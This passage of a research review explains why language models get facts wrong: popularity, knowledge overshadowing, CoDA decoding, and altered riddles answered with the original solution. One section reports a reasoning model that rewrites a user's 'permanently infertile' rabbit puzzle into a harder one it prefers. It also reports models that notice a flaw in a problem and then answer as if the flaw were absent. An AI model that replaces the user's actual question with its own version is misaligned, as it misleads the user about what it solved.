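Here x is a question's rank on the signal and y is its rank on the outcome. x̂ and ŷ are the ranks predicted from the other two signals. Subtracting them from x and y leaves the part of each rank that the other two signals don't explain.

In the five open models, accuracy on questions about films had a partial correlation of 0.22 to 0.35 with how strongly the film was associated with its real director. The film's fame mattered about as much as this association, but the director's fame had almost no partial correlation with accuracy. Reading a lot about a director therefore doesn't seem to help a model unless the text also mentions the film.

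Birthplaces again differed. In Llama and Qwen 2, the fame of the right city was the best predictor of accuracy, with partial correlations of 0.26 and 0.32. A model that guesses famous cities would produce this pattern, because it would be right about the players born there. If Llama and Qwen 2 do this, some of their right answers come from the same guessing that produces most of their wrong ones.

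The researchers measured confidence as the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Confidence was often far too high. Qwen 2.5 32B got 8% of birthplaces right with an average confidence of 80%. Among wrong answers about films and songs, confidence tended to be higher when the answer was more strongly associated with the subject. For films, the partial correlation was 0.18 to 0.27 in the open models and 0.50 in ChatGPT. So a model that mistakes a film's producer for its director will probably be more confident than one that names an unrelated person. The relationship was no weaker in the larger Qwen 2.5 models than in the smallest one. It was absent for birthplaces, perhaps because few articles mention both a player and any particular city.

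Association can still help identify errors, because it is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Ni and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether an answer was right. Given only the model's confidence, the network had an AUROC of 0.840, and adding the association count raised this to 0.877. They also report that using all three signals lowered the average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254. A standard correction that uses only the model's confidence lowered it to 0.305, so most of that drop has little to do with popularity.

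The study can't show that popularity causes the errors or the overconfidence. Its counts also come from Wikipedia, because the researchers had no access to the models' training data.

### Whether models judge fame by their training text

The developers of OLMo publish its training text, so researchers can count how often a name appears in it. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched all 7.4 trillion tokens for the names of people, places, organisations, artworks and products. For each of the five types, they took 5,000 names from Wikidata and kept the 200 rarest and 200 most common, for a total of 2,000.

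The researchers then asked two versions of OLMo to judge how popular each name was, either by scoring it from 0 to 1,000 or by comparing names in pairs. They converted the comparisons into a ranking. The comparisons agreed better than the scores with the number of times each name appeared in the training text. The table shows how closely page views and the models' comparisons correlated with those counts.

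| | All names | Rarest names | Commonest names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 3 7B's comparisons | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B's comparisons | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow the training text more closely than they follow real-world popularity. The published correlations don't quite test this, because they compare page views and the models' judgments with the training text, but not with each other. The judgments might agree with page views just as well as they do with the training text. The table does show that the larger model's judgments match the training text more closely than page views do.

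Another reason the correlations across all names are high is that the sample contains only very rare and very common names, so any measure that can tell the two groups apart will do well. Within each group, the agreement is much weaker. Among the rarest names, page views had almost no relationship with the training counts, which is a problem for studies that use page views to measure how obscure something is.

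Popularity could also influence a model's recommendations, where there may be no single right answer. If a user asks for papers on a topic, the model can choose the ones that appeared most often in its training data. Smith and colleagues point out that well-established works may be over-represented in their lists of references for this reason, though they didn't measure how famous the listed works were. A famous paper may be a good recommendation, but a model that keeps recommending the same papers would not help a user who wants something less obvious.

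### Familiar conclusions and invalid arguments

Popularity can also distort a model's answers on a task that requires no factual knowledge. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested three models on whether one statement follows from another. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't, even though the conclusion is true.

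The researchers replaced the original premises with random ones, so that the conclusions rarely followed. They also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true, as a rough test of whether its training text had contained the claim. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were about twice as likely to call an invalid inference valid when they considered the conclusion true. About 10% of the random premises implied the conclusion by accident, too few to explain most of the difference.

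The models were also 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept an invalid inference when the premise used a rarer expression than the conclusion. Word frequency is often a useful guide, because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones and a specific claim often implies a general one. For example, anyone who sprints also runs. But word frequency doesn't determine whether a particular inference is valid.

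Swapping the names in a statement shouldn't affect the answer either. If India exports tons of rice, then India exports rice, and the inference is just as valid with Helsinki and apples in their place. Yet the models did worse with frequent names than with rare ones. A familiar name usually helps on factual questions, but here the models had to ignore what they had learned about the name. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

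### Errors that popularity doesn't explain

Some errors occur even though the model can recall the fact. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes cases in which Llama 2 7B got a fact right with one wording and wrong with another. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". But when the prompt was "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field?", it replied that the biographical information provided didn't make this clear.

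They sorted about 200 of the errors into wrong names, expressions of uncertainty and irrelevant replies, and grouped them by the subject's page views. The mix of error types hardly changed between groups, and the least viewed and most viewed groups each had 28 wrong names.

This result shows that the kind of error didn't depend on popularity, but it doesn't show whether the number of errors did. Each group contained about 50 errors, so the sample can't be used to compare how many errors different subjects produced. In a separate analysis, Jiang and colleagues found a weak tendency for less viewed subjects to produce more errors.

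Cheang and colleagues found a clearer exception. In their tests of Llama 3 8B, errors were rarer overall for popular subjects, but errors based on a strong association with the subject were more common. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, as the researchers suggest they may, such errors could be a substantial share of the errors users see.

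## How a well-known fact displaces a detail in the question

When a user asked Qwen-Chat, a chat model from Alibaba, "Who is a very famous African researcher in machine learning area?", it answered Yoshua Bengio. Bengio is a famous machine learning researcher, but he is Canadian. The errors that Cheang and colleagues found on popular subjects came from a strong link between the subject and a wrong fact. Here, most of the question's wording is strongly linked to Bengio, and the word "African", which rules him out, has too little influence on the answer.

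Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, named this error knowledge overshadowing. If A is the part of a question that dominates and B is the detail that loses its influence, then

p(answer | A and B) ≈ p(answer | A)

and the model answers much as it would if the question didn't contain B. The researchers call the results amalgamated hallucinations because each one mixes parts of true statements. Bengio is a famous machine-learning researcher, and some famous machine-learning researchers are African. The model attached the name from the first statement to the description in the second.

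### Common and rare facts that share their wording

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, studied the error under controlled conditions by training models on groups of statements that shared most of their wording. One group paired questions about where six events took place with made-up answers, which the models couldn't have learned in pretraining. The answer was Dubai for five of the events, such as the composer Leonardo Balada accepting a job and moving to Paris, and Istanbul for the sixth, in which the company Majorette moved its headquarters from Paris to London. A model that answers Dubai to the question about Majorette has replaced the rare answer with the common one.

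A model that ignored the events and always answered Dubai would be right five times out of six. "Popular" here therefore means an answer that many different statements share, rather than one fact that the training text repeats. The error resembles the blind guesses that Kang and colleagues trained into Llama 2, except that the models here had seen the right answer in training.

If m statements have the common answer and n have the rare one, the relative popularity is

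P = m / n

which is 5 in this group. The relative length compares the whole question with the words that distinguish the rare case:

L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) / (distinguishing tokens)

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word is "singer" and the other six words are shared. If each word counts as one token, L = (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. In the published version of the paper's example of what length might do, an unnamed model with 7 billion weights completed the sentence with Hyon Song-wol, a North Korean singer. When the sentence also described North Korea as "a country with a unique political system and limited global interaction", which raises L to 18, the model answered Kim Jong Un.

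The relative hallucination rate, R, measures how often the displacement happens:

R = p(common answer | rare question) / p(common answer | common question)

If a model answers Dubai to 90% of the questions where that is right and to 45% of those where it is wrong, R is 0.45 / 0.90 = 50%. The division matters because a model that has hardly learned the common answer will rarely give it in the wrong place, so its low error rate would not show whether it had used the distinguishing words.

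### The log-linear law

Zhang and colleagues report that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the relative popularity:

R(P) = α log(P / Pc)

The constants α and Pc come from fitting the line to the data. Multiplying P by ten gives

R(10P) − R(P) = α log(10P / Pc) − α log(P / Pc) = α log 10

The result does not depend on P, so each tenfold rise in popularity adds the same amount to R. In an invented example where this amount is 20 percentage points, R might be 20% at a popularity ratio of 1:1, 40% at 10:1 and 60% at 100:1. The researchers give equations of the same form for L and for model size.

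The equation can only hold over a limited range of P, because R is a rate and must stay between 0% and 100%. R is zero when P equals Pc, negative when P is lower, and above 100% when P is large enough.

To find the law, the researchers trained models from scratch on sentences made of random tokens. This let them set every ratio exactly, which they couldn't do with real text because it expresses the same fact in too many ways to count exactly. They varied P from 2:1 to 100:1 and L from 1:1 to 100:1, holding each at 5:1 when they varied another factor. The models ranged from a Pythia model with 160 million weights, part of a family of small open models, to a Llama model with 13 billion. In the published plots for popularity and length, R lies between roughly 20% and 60%.

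They then fine-tuned models on seven kinds of made-up fact or task in ordinary language, including the times and places of events, questions with "not" in them, and comparisons of numbers. They used the law fitted to the random sentences to predict R, and scored each prediction by its relative error:

|predicted rate − actual rate| / actual rate

The average error was 8.0%. If the actual rate were 50%, an error of that size would put the prediction 4 percentage points too high or too low. A formula that worked this well for any training set would let developers estimate one kind of error before training a model.

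### How much data is behind the law

The fine-tuning tests were very small. For each task and each ratio, Zhang and colleagues built ten groups, each with one rare statement and between 2 and 100 common ones. That accounts exactly for the 1,980 examples they report per task:

10 × (3 + 6 + 11 + 26 + 51 + 101) = 1,980

The rate at each ratio was based on only ten rare facts. Averaging over five training runs reduces the noise from training, but not the effect of choosing those particular ten facts. The random data set was also small. The paper gives its size as 19.6 million tokens in the text and 1.96 million in the table, both far smaller than the trillions of tokens in a real pretraining set.

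The predictions may also have been easier to meet than they sound. In the published plots for model size, the rate R ranges from about 20% to 40% for random sentences and from about 35% to 60% for questions with "not". One curve with fixed constants could hardly come within 8% of both, so the researchers presumably adjusted at least one constant for each task. In that case, the law predicted how steeply the rate would rise but not how high it would be.

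The group's own earlier results are another check. The 2024 paper reported R for random sentences at four ratios, in per cent.

| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 66.3 | 71.1 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| Pythia 1B | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 |
| Pythia 160M | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 |

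Displacement rose with popularity in every row. Under the law, going from 25:1 to 50:1 should also add as much displacement as going from 50:1 to 100:1, because both double the ratio. For Pythia 1.4B, the first doubling added 16.7 percentage points and the second added 0.4. For Pythia 2.8B, they added 1.9 and 5.7. Rates this close to 100% have little room to rise, which explains some of the unevenness. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the locations of events, the same two doublings added 8.4 and 6.6 points, much closer to the equal increases the law predicts.

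The rates also differ widely. Llama's rate was 78.5% at 10:1 in 2024, while the rates in the 2025 paper's popularity plot stop at about 60% for every model. The evidence that a more popular rival does more damage is good, but the constants seem to depend heavily on the training setup.

### Single answers from large models

For large models whose training text is secret, Zhang and colleagues changed only the wording of the question. They used Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a cat is sealed in a box with a radioactive source that has an even chance of triggering its death. GPT-4o correctly answered 0% to a one-sentence question about how likely a dead cat is to be alive when the box is opened. It answered 50% to a longer question that listed the contents of the box, starting with a dead cat and a radioactive substance.

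The researchers attribute the change to length, because "dead" made up a smaller share of the second question. But that question also differed in content, since it described the famous experiment in much more detail. Padding the short question with irrelevant text would have been a better test of length. The paper also reports only one answer to each version, and GPT-4o might have answered differently on another run.

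In another example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked who wrote a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". It correctly named Yi Tay, but instead of replacing him with a better-known author, it added one: Kaplan, who led a much better-known paper on scaling laws.

The 2024 paper includes examples from OLMo-7B, whose training text is public, so the researchers could count mentions. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo listed Fei-Fei Li but also Yann LeCun and Bengio, who are men. The researchers counted 431 mentions for the male version of the phrase and none for the female one. Because the female version never appeared, this is a poor example of one set of facts displacing another, although the text must have mentioned individual women in the field. The list also included Emine Saner, a female journalist, so in her case the model kept "female" but lost "AI scientist".

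### A side effect of generalisation

Zhang and colleagues think overshadowing is a by-product of generalisation, which makes language models useful. A model that has learned a pattern from many examples applies it to new questions that look similar. After training on many statements about events in Dubai, the model produces "Dubai" from the shared wording alone, even for an event where the pattern doesn't hold.

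One experiment in the 2024 paper supports this by varying how strongly a model generalises. It used weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small during training and that developers use to improve performance on new examples. With more weight decay, the models displaced rare facts more often. Displacement also rose and fell with the extent to which different training examples push the weights in the same direction, which tends to be high when a model is learning a general pattern.

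The researchers add a mathematical argument, which is weaker. They derive an upper limit on a model's error on the common facts. One term in it is

√( log(1/δ) / 2m )

where δ is the chance that the limit fails. With a hundred times as many common statements, this term shrinks to a tenth, so the model should generalise better about them. Another term shrinks as L grows. But the limit applies only to the common facts and does not say what happens to the rare one. It also falls with the square root of m, which isn't the logarithmic pattern in the law, and the derivation treats everything except m and L as constant, so it gives no reason for larger models to do worse.

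### Displacement and rarity

The training data count against the explanation that models get the rare fact wrong simply because it is rare, as in the results from PopQA and other tests of obscure knowledge. Each group had one rare statement, and only the number of common ones changed. With 100 common statements instead of 2, the rare statement made up a smaller share of the data but appeared just as many times, and the models still replaced it with the common fact more often.

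Zhang and colleagues also argue that a better-documented fact can displace one that is itself well documented. If only the ratio matters, 1,000 statements against 100,000 should have the same effect as 1 against 100. Their experiments can't confirm this, because the rare fact never had more than one statement. An OLMo example offers some support. When asked for outstanding Black scientists, the model named people who aren't Black, although the researchers counted 15,204 mentions of the Black version of the phrase, against 120,650 of the alternative. But this is a single response, and the counts don't show how many of those mentions named a particular scientist.

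Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer a way to describe the difference. They measure how strongly some words in the input, which need not be next to each other, are associated with words in the output:

Ψ = log [ p(output words | input contains the trigger) / p(output words) ]

If a name appears in 1% of all outputs but in 20% of those where the input contains the trigger, Ψ is log 20, or about 3. In overshadowing, the wrong answer has a much stronger association with part of the question than the right answer has with any part. When a fact is merely rare, neither answer has a strong association, and the model picks more or less at random. If a question is repeated, the model should therefore make the same confident mistake each time when the fact is overshadowed, but give different guesses when it is merely obscure.

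Sun and colleagues' account also covers cases in which no rival fact shares most of the wording. Given a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El", OLMo-7B continued with Elton John, who is English. "Elvis Crespo" would have fitted. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made Elton John more likely. This detail gave no reason to choose him, but the film's title is strongly associated with his name because he wrote songs for it. Sun and colleagues found matching associations in OLMo's training text.

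### Displacement that fades as training continues

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, repeated the experiment with random sentences but measured displacement after every pass through the data. They trained four Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. In many runs, the displacement rate rose to nearly 100% early in training and later fell to zero. In those runs, the models first learned the common answer and applied it everywhere, then learned the exceptions.

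The researchers' explanation is that nearly all of the total error at first comes from the common statements, because there are so many of them. Once the model gets those right, the rare statements make up a growing share of the remaining error, and further training begins to correct them. The researchers tracked this share, and the displacement rate started to fall as the share approached its peak.

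A law that gives one rate for each ratio faces a serious difficulty if the rate falls from nearly 100% to zero during training, because any measurement then depends partly on how long the model has trained. Zhang and colleagues made 40 passes through their data and say they trained until the models converged, yet well-known facts still displaced many rare ones in their models. The two groups used the same learning rate and similar amounts of random text for at least some models, and it isn't clear why their final results differed.

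Huang and colleagues also found that higher popularity shortened the period of displacement. This seems to contradict the law, but they kept the total amount of text fixed, so a higher ratio left fewer rare facts to learn. At six tokens per statement, 2.6 million tokens hold about 72,000 groups at 5:1 but only about 4,300 at 100:1. Each group contains one rare fact, so the model has far fewer exceptions to memorise at 100:1, which is much easier. Neither experiment varies the ratio while keeping both the number of exceptions and the amount of training fixed.

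As displacement fell, more of the models' components gave the distinguishing token over 0.2 of their attention, the share each of the five input tokens would get if attention were spread evenly. When displacement rose, some of these components stopped doing so. In one model, a component of this kind in layer 5 fed into the point where the right answer overtook the common one. This fits the idea that the distinguishing word loses its influence, but the change in attention may not have caused the change in answers.

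Developers don't usually train a large model on the same pretraining text 40 times. Huang and colleagues suggest that large models keep displacing rare facts because training ends before it has corrected all these errors, and that the huge variety of facts in real text slows the correction. Their largest data set had 26 million tokens, so applying the result to a model trained on trillions is speculative.

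### Whether larger models do worse

The law's most surprising prediction is that displacement increases with model size. In the North Korean example, the model with 7 billion weights answered the short question with a singer's name, and one with 13 billion answered it with Kim Jong Un's. Zhang and colleagues argue that a larger model compresses its training text more efficiently, and that less frequent facts are absorbed into the patterns of frequent ones. They also cite evidence that as models grow, they memorise frequent text faster than rare text.

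The 2024 results support this only modestly. Averaged over the four ratios, R for the Pythia family was 77.3% at 160 million weights, between 78.4% and 78.7% for the three middle sizes, and 82.1% at 2.8 billion. At 100:1, the smallest model did worse than the largest. The differences between families are larger. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the times of events, Llama 2 7B had a rate of 45.7% at 10:1 and Pythia 410M had 16.5%, but these models differ in pretraining as well as size.

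In the 2025 fine-tuning experiments, the researchers also trained the smaller and larger models differently. They updated the weights of Pythia and Phi-2 after every 16 examples, but updated those of GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B after every example. With the same number of passes through the data, the larger models received 16 times as many updates at the same learning rate. Since displacement can rise and fall steeply during training, this could account for some of the apparent effect of size.

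In experiments by Huang and colleagues, larger Pythia models started displacing rare facts earlier but also recovered faster. A larger model could therefore look better or worse than a smaller one, depending on when someone measures them.

Other evidence on size mostly concerns different errors. The reference lists collected by Smith and colleagues became more accurate as models grew. They suggest that facts interfere with each other because a model has to store more of them than it has separate directions for. In their model, the typical overlap between two facts is proportional to

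1 / √N

where N is the number of dimensions available for storing facts. Four times as many dimensions would halve the overlap, so a larger model should confuse its facts less. That is nearly the opposite of the compression argument, but their test never set a common fact against a rare one.

Both findings could be true. A larger model might recall more rare facts when asked about them plainly, but still give the popular answer when the wording strongly suggests it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses obscure questions to estimate the size of closed models, cites both the law of overshadowing and Kandpal and colleagues' finding that accuracy on rare facts rises with model size, and doesn't treat them as contradictory.

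*When Less is More* (2026) partly supports the claim about size. It examined a related error in models that compress a text into a shorter form for later use. For example, a compressor reconstructs "Germany" from a text that says Einstein was born in France. Larger compressors were more prone to replace what the text said with what they had learned, though faithfulness didn't change steadily with size. The text in that test contradicted a known fact, whereas in overshadowing both facts are true and both were in the training data.

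OLMo's training text is public, so researchers could test this more directly. They could find thousands of pairs of real facts with similar wording, count how often each fact appears in the text, and ask OLMo models of different sizes the same questions. They would need to check separately that each model can recall the rarer fact, so they don't mistake missing knowledge for displacement.

### Comparing the answers with and without a word

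If a detail has lost most of its influence, deleting it should hardly change the model's probabilities. CoDA, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose for reducing the error, uses this first to find the neglected word and then to strengthen it. The software hides one token of the question at a time and compares the probabilities of possible next tokens with and without it. Once it has found a word that seems to be overshadowed, it gives each candidate y a new score:

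score(y) = log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question without the word)

The subtraction removes what the rest of the question would have produced anyway. The table uses invented probabilities for the question about a famous African researcher and treats each name as a single token.

| Candidate | With "African" | Without "African" | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yoshua Bengio | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
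| Geoffrey Hinton | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| An African researcher | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.61 |

Ordinary decoding outputs the most likely candidate, which here would be Bengio. CoDA outputs the African researcher, whose probability is five times as high when the question contains "African" as when it doesn't (the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61).

Without a further rule, CoDA could choose a nonsense token because its probability had risen from one in a million to one in ten thousand. CoDA therefore considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top candidate's probability, so the cutoff here is 0.005. Some tokens may pass this test only when the word is present. For these, CoDA subtracts the lowest log probability among the tokens that the word made less likely, so that they can compete with the others.

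The researchers tested CoDA on their own questions and on NQ-Swap, which measures whether a model follows a passage in which the real answer has been replaced by another name. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one.

| Test | Model | Ordinary decoding | CoDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Times of events | Llama 2 7B | 41.4 | 65.0 |
| Times of events | Mistral 7B | 39.5 | 61.2 |
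| Random tokens | Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 46.8 |
| Random tokens | Mistral 7B | 21.6 | 49.5 |
| NQ-Swap | Llama 2 7B | 8.5 | 26.8 |
| NQ-Swap | Mistral 7B | 12.6 | 27.7 |

The paper highlights its largest gains, which were 27.9 points on its own questions, 18.3 on NQ-Swap and 13.1 on MemoTrap, a test with altered proverbs. Asking Llama to reason step by step slightly lowered its score on the times of events, to 40.4%. DoLa, an earlier decoding method that compares a model's layers, raised the original score to 53.6%, an improvement about half as large as CoDA's. CoDA had small, mixed effects on five general tests. Llama lost 1.8 points on a test of everyday reasoning and 1.5 on one of academic knowledge, and gained between 0.3 and 2.2 on the other three.

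CoDA still left more than a third of the answers wrong on every test in the table, and nearly three-quarters on NQ-Swap. One reason is that it can only amplify an influence that exists. If "African" made no difference at all, every score would be zero and there would be nothing to amplify. An earlier version, in the 2024 paper, helped less as the common answer became more dominant. On random sentences, it cut Llama's rate of displacement from 56.3% to 38.5% at a ratio of 10:1, but only from 96.1% to 82.6% at 100:1.

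The method also requires access to the model's probabilities and up to one extra run for every token in the question. Zhang and colleagues found that a simpler approach, repeating the neglected detail, didn't work reliably. It lowered Llama's rate from 89.5% to 83.2% at 50:1 but raised it from 56.3% to 60.4% at 10:1.

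## Why altered versions of famous puzzles get the original answer

In a well-known riddle from the 1970s, a father and son are in a car accident. The father dies, and the surgeon who sees the boy in the operating room cries out, "It is my son!" *Decoding Stumpers* (2023), a comparison of people and early language models, includes a version of the riddle, in which the question is how this could be true. The surgeon is the boy's mother, but many people miss this because they assume surgeons are men.

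In 2025, researchers in New York and Israel changed the riddle so that the surgeon was explicitly the boy's father. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where several of the researchers work.

The original riddle takes a little reasoning. The surgeon calls the boy "my son", so the surgeon is one of his parents. The father is dead, which leaves the mother, if we ignore the possibility that the boy has two fathers. An altered version might mention "the surgeon, who is the boy's father" and ask how the surgeon is related to the boy. This version takes no reasoning, because the words "who is the boy's father" answer the question.

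The rest of the wording still matches the riddle, though. Texts that mention the accident, the hospital and the surgeon's exclamation nearly always name the mother, so pretraining makes "mother" a very likely answer after them. Only five words make "father" more likely, and few training texts combine them with the rest. This resembles overshadowing, with a whole riddle overriding one clause. The log-linear law would predict a high risk of this error because the riddle is so widely repeated.

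### Proverbs, puzzles and riddles

MemoTrap, a task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), was an early test of this problem. One prompt asked for a quote ending in "heavy" and began it with "Absence makes the heart grow". The model had to choose between "heavy" and "fonder". In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as the models got larger, and GPT-4 did worse than random guessing and worse than every GPT-3 model. The test is flawed, however, because a model could choose "fonder" and still follow the instruction by continuing "and the suitcase heavy".

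Puzzles with a single clear answer avoid this. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and made small edits meant to make each answer obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The problem is to determine whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

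Four people graded the answers by hand. The table gives the percentage that were correct for some of the models.

| Model | Original puzzles | Easier versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77 | 49 |
| o1 | 87 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 63 |
| o3 | 88 | 74 |

(The paper's text gives smaller drops for Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3 than its table does. These figures come from the table.)

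The graders also looked for assumptions or steps that the models had wrongly carried over from the original. They found some in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and 38 of o1's. In 31 of GPT-4o's solutions and 22 of o1's, the model gave a wrong answer by reproducing the original solution almost exactly.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop with 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the altered ones. When a model found an unintended but valid answer, the researchers reworded the puzzle, so ambiguity should account for few of the errors.

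The most recent of these tests, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), compares how models from early 2026 answer 30 riddles and altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models answered every riddle ten times without extended reasoning. On average, they got 84.9% of the originals right and 50.7% of the altered versions.

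The researchers also tested how well the models had memorised the original riddles by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking it to continue word for word. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Model | Riddles recited almost exactly | Originals answered correctly | Altered versions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 98 | 35 |
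| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96 | 86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94 | 47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 75 | 57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73 | 50 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 74 | 51 |

Models have since become better at ordinary puzzles. In *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% of a sample of 255 human-written puzzles. But those puzzles keep their original wording, so the score doesn't measure how well late-2026 models handle altered ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the original riddles and the lowest on the altered versions.

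### Medical cases and pictures

The researchers who altered the surgeon riddle also changed a standard case in medical ethics. In the original, religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child, and the doctor has to decide whether to override them. In the altered version, the parents have already consented. Many models still recommended overriding the refusal, though Mount Sinai's account gives no error rates. This mistake is more worrying than a wrong answer to a riddle, because a doctor who followed the advice would be trying to override parents who agree with the treatment.

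A similar problem arises in diagnosis when most of a patient's symptoms suggest a common disease but a small detail rules it out. *MedEinst* (2026) tested models on cases with subtle evidence against the expected diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than less capable models on ordinary cases, but the altered cases misled it more often, at a rate of 60.9%. The paper argues that larger models learn the usual patterns so well that they become overconfident. That is hard to check for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 because their developers don't publish their sizes.

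Models that read images make the same kind of mistake when they count. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked models to count the legs in 273 generated pictures of animals with one extra leg. The pictures showed 23 kinds of bird and 68 kinds of mammal, each in three image sizes. A model that answers "four" for a five-legged dog has given the number of legs that dogs normally have.

That answer could have two causes, however. The model may detect five legs but let what it learned about dogs in training override the picture, or it may be bad at counting legs and give the usual number instead. Pictures of imaginary animals with five legs would help to separate the two, because those animals have no usual number of legs.

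### Recalling the original answer

The simplest explanation for these errors is that the model recalls the famous answer. Fascendini and colleagues' memorisation test supports this. After allowing for differences between models and between riddles, they found that better recall of a riddle's text went with more right answers to the original and fewer to the altered version. Each standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the altered version. If the chance of a right answer started at 50%, it would rise to 59% for the original and fall to 43% for the altered version.

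A 7-point fall is small compared with the average drop of 34 points between the original and altered riddles. Qwen3.5 reproduced only one of the 30 riddles almost exactly, yet its accuracy fell by 23 points. It may have memorised the answers without the exact wording, so the test could understate the effect of memory. Memorising a riddle doesn't always lead to the error, since Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and answered 86% of the altered versions correctly.

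### Looking for a trick that isn't there

A model could also have learned a general habit of giving clever answers to questions phrased like riddles. Fascendini and colleagues prefer this explanation. They classified 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles as "inventive", meaning the model looked for a trick instead of taking the question literally.

That figure doesn't separate habit from recall. "The horse is called Sunday" counts as inventive whether the model recalled it from training or generated it as a new answer. It would help to count how many wrong answers were the original riddle's answer and how many were new tricks, since new tricks would be good evidence of a habit.

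Expecting a trick is partly sensible because nearly every riddle online has one. Fascendini and colleagues accept this but argue that models should check whether a particular question calls for a trick answer. Models do so to some extent, since the share of inventive answers fell from 82.7% on the original puzzles to 49.7% on the altered versions.

### Taking the change for a mistake

Perhaps the model detects the change but treats it as the user's mistake and answers the original riddle. People do this too. Someone who hears one of the altered riddles, "What do you call a fly with wings?", might reasonably suspect that the speaker has misremembered the joke "What do you call a fly without wings?", whose answer is "a walk".

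How reasonable this is depends on the change. The odds that the user made a slip are

(slips / deliberate changes) × (chance of this wording from a slip / chance of this wording from a deliberate change)

Suppose slips are ten times as common as deliberate changes. If 1 in 50 slips and 1 in 5 deliberate changes would produce "Monday" instead of "Sunday", the odds of a slip are 10 × 0.02 / 0.2 = 1, so the change is as likely to be a slip as deliberate. But hardly anyone would add "who is the boy's father" by accident. If only 1 in 1,000 slips would produce that clause, the odds of a slip are 10 × 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.05, or about a 5% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show why this explanation is much more plausible for the cowboy than for the surgeon.

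It is weaker still for the transfusion case. A doctor who writes that the parents have consented is describing a patient, and a model that suspected an error should ask about it. When it is unclear which version of a riddle the user meant, a helpful reply would mention both. The prompt in *The Riddle Riddle* left little room for that because it required one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation.

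Some models write that they are setting the change aside. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes an altered version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, in which the number of pairs normally grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. The altered puzzle starts with a pair that is "permanently infertile", so there is only ever one pair. A model without reasoning got this right. A reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, reinterpreted the rabbits as "temporarily infertile" and went back to the Fibonacci numbers. It wrote that the puzzle was too easy as written, not that the user had made a mistake, so it may have changed the puzzle out of a habit of looking for harder problems.

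*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found clearer corrections when it tested models on problems with a built-in flaw. One older model noted the flaw in eight replies. In three it corrected the problem's input, but in the other five it calculated results for a state that can't exist, such as the forces left in a beam after a load that would have made it collapse. Models sometimes correct a question, but even after noticing a flaw they may answer as if it weren't there.

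### Tests that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts different results in three simple tests.

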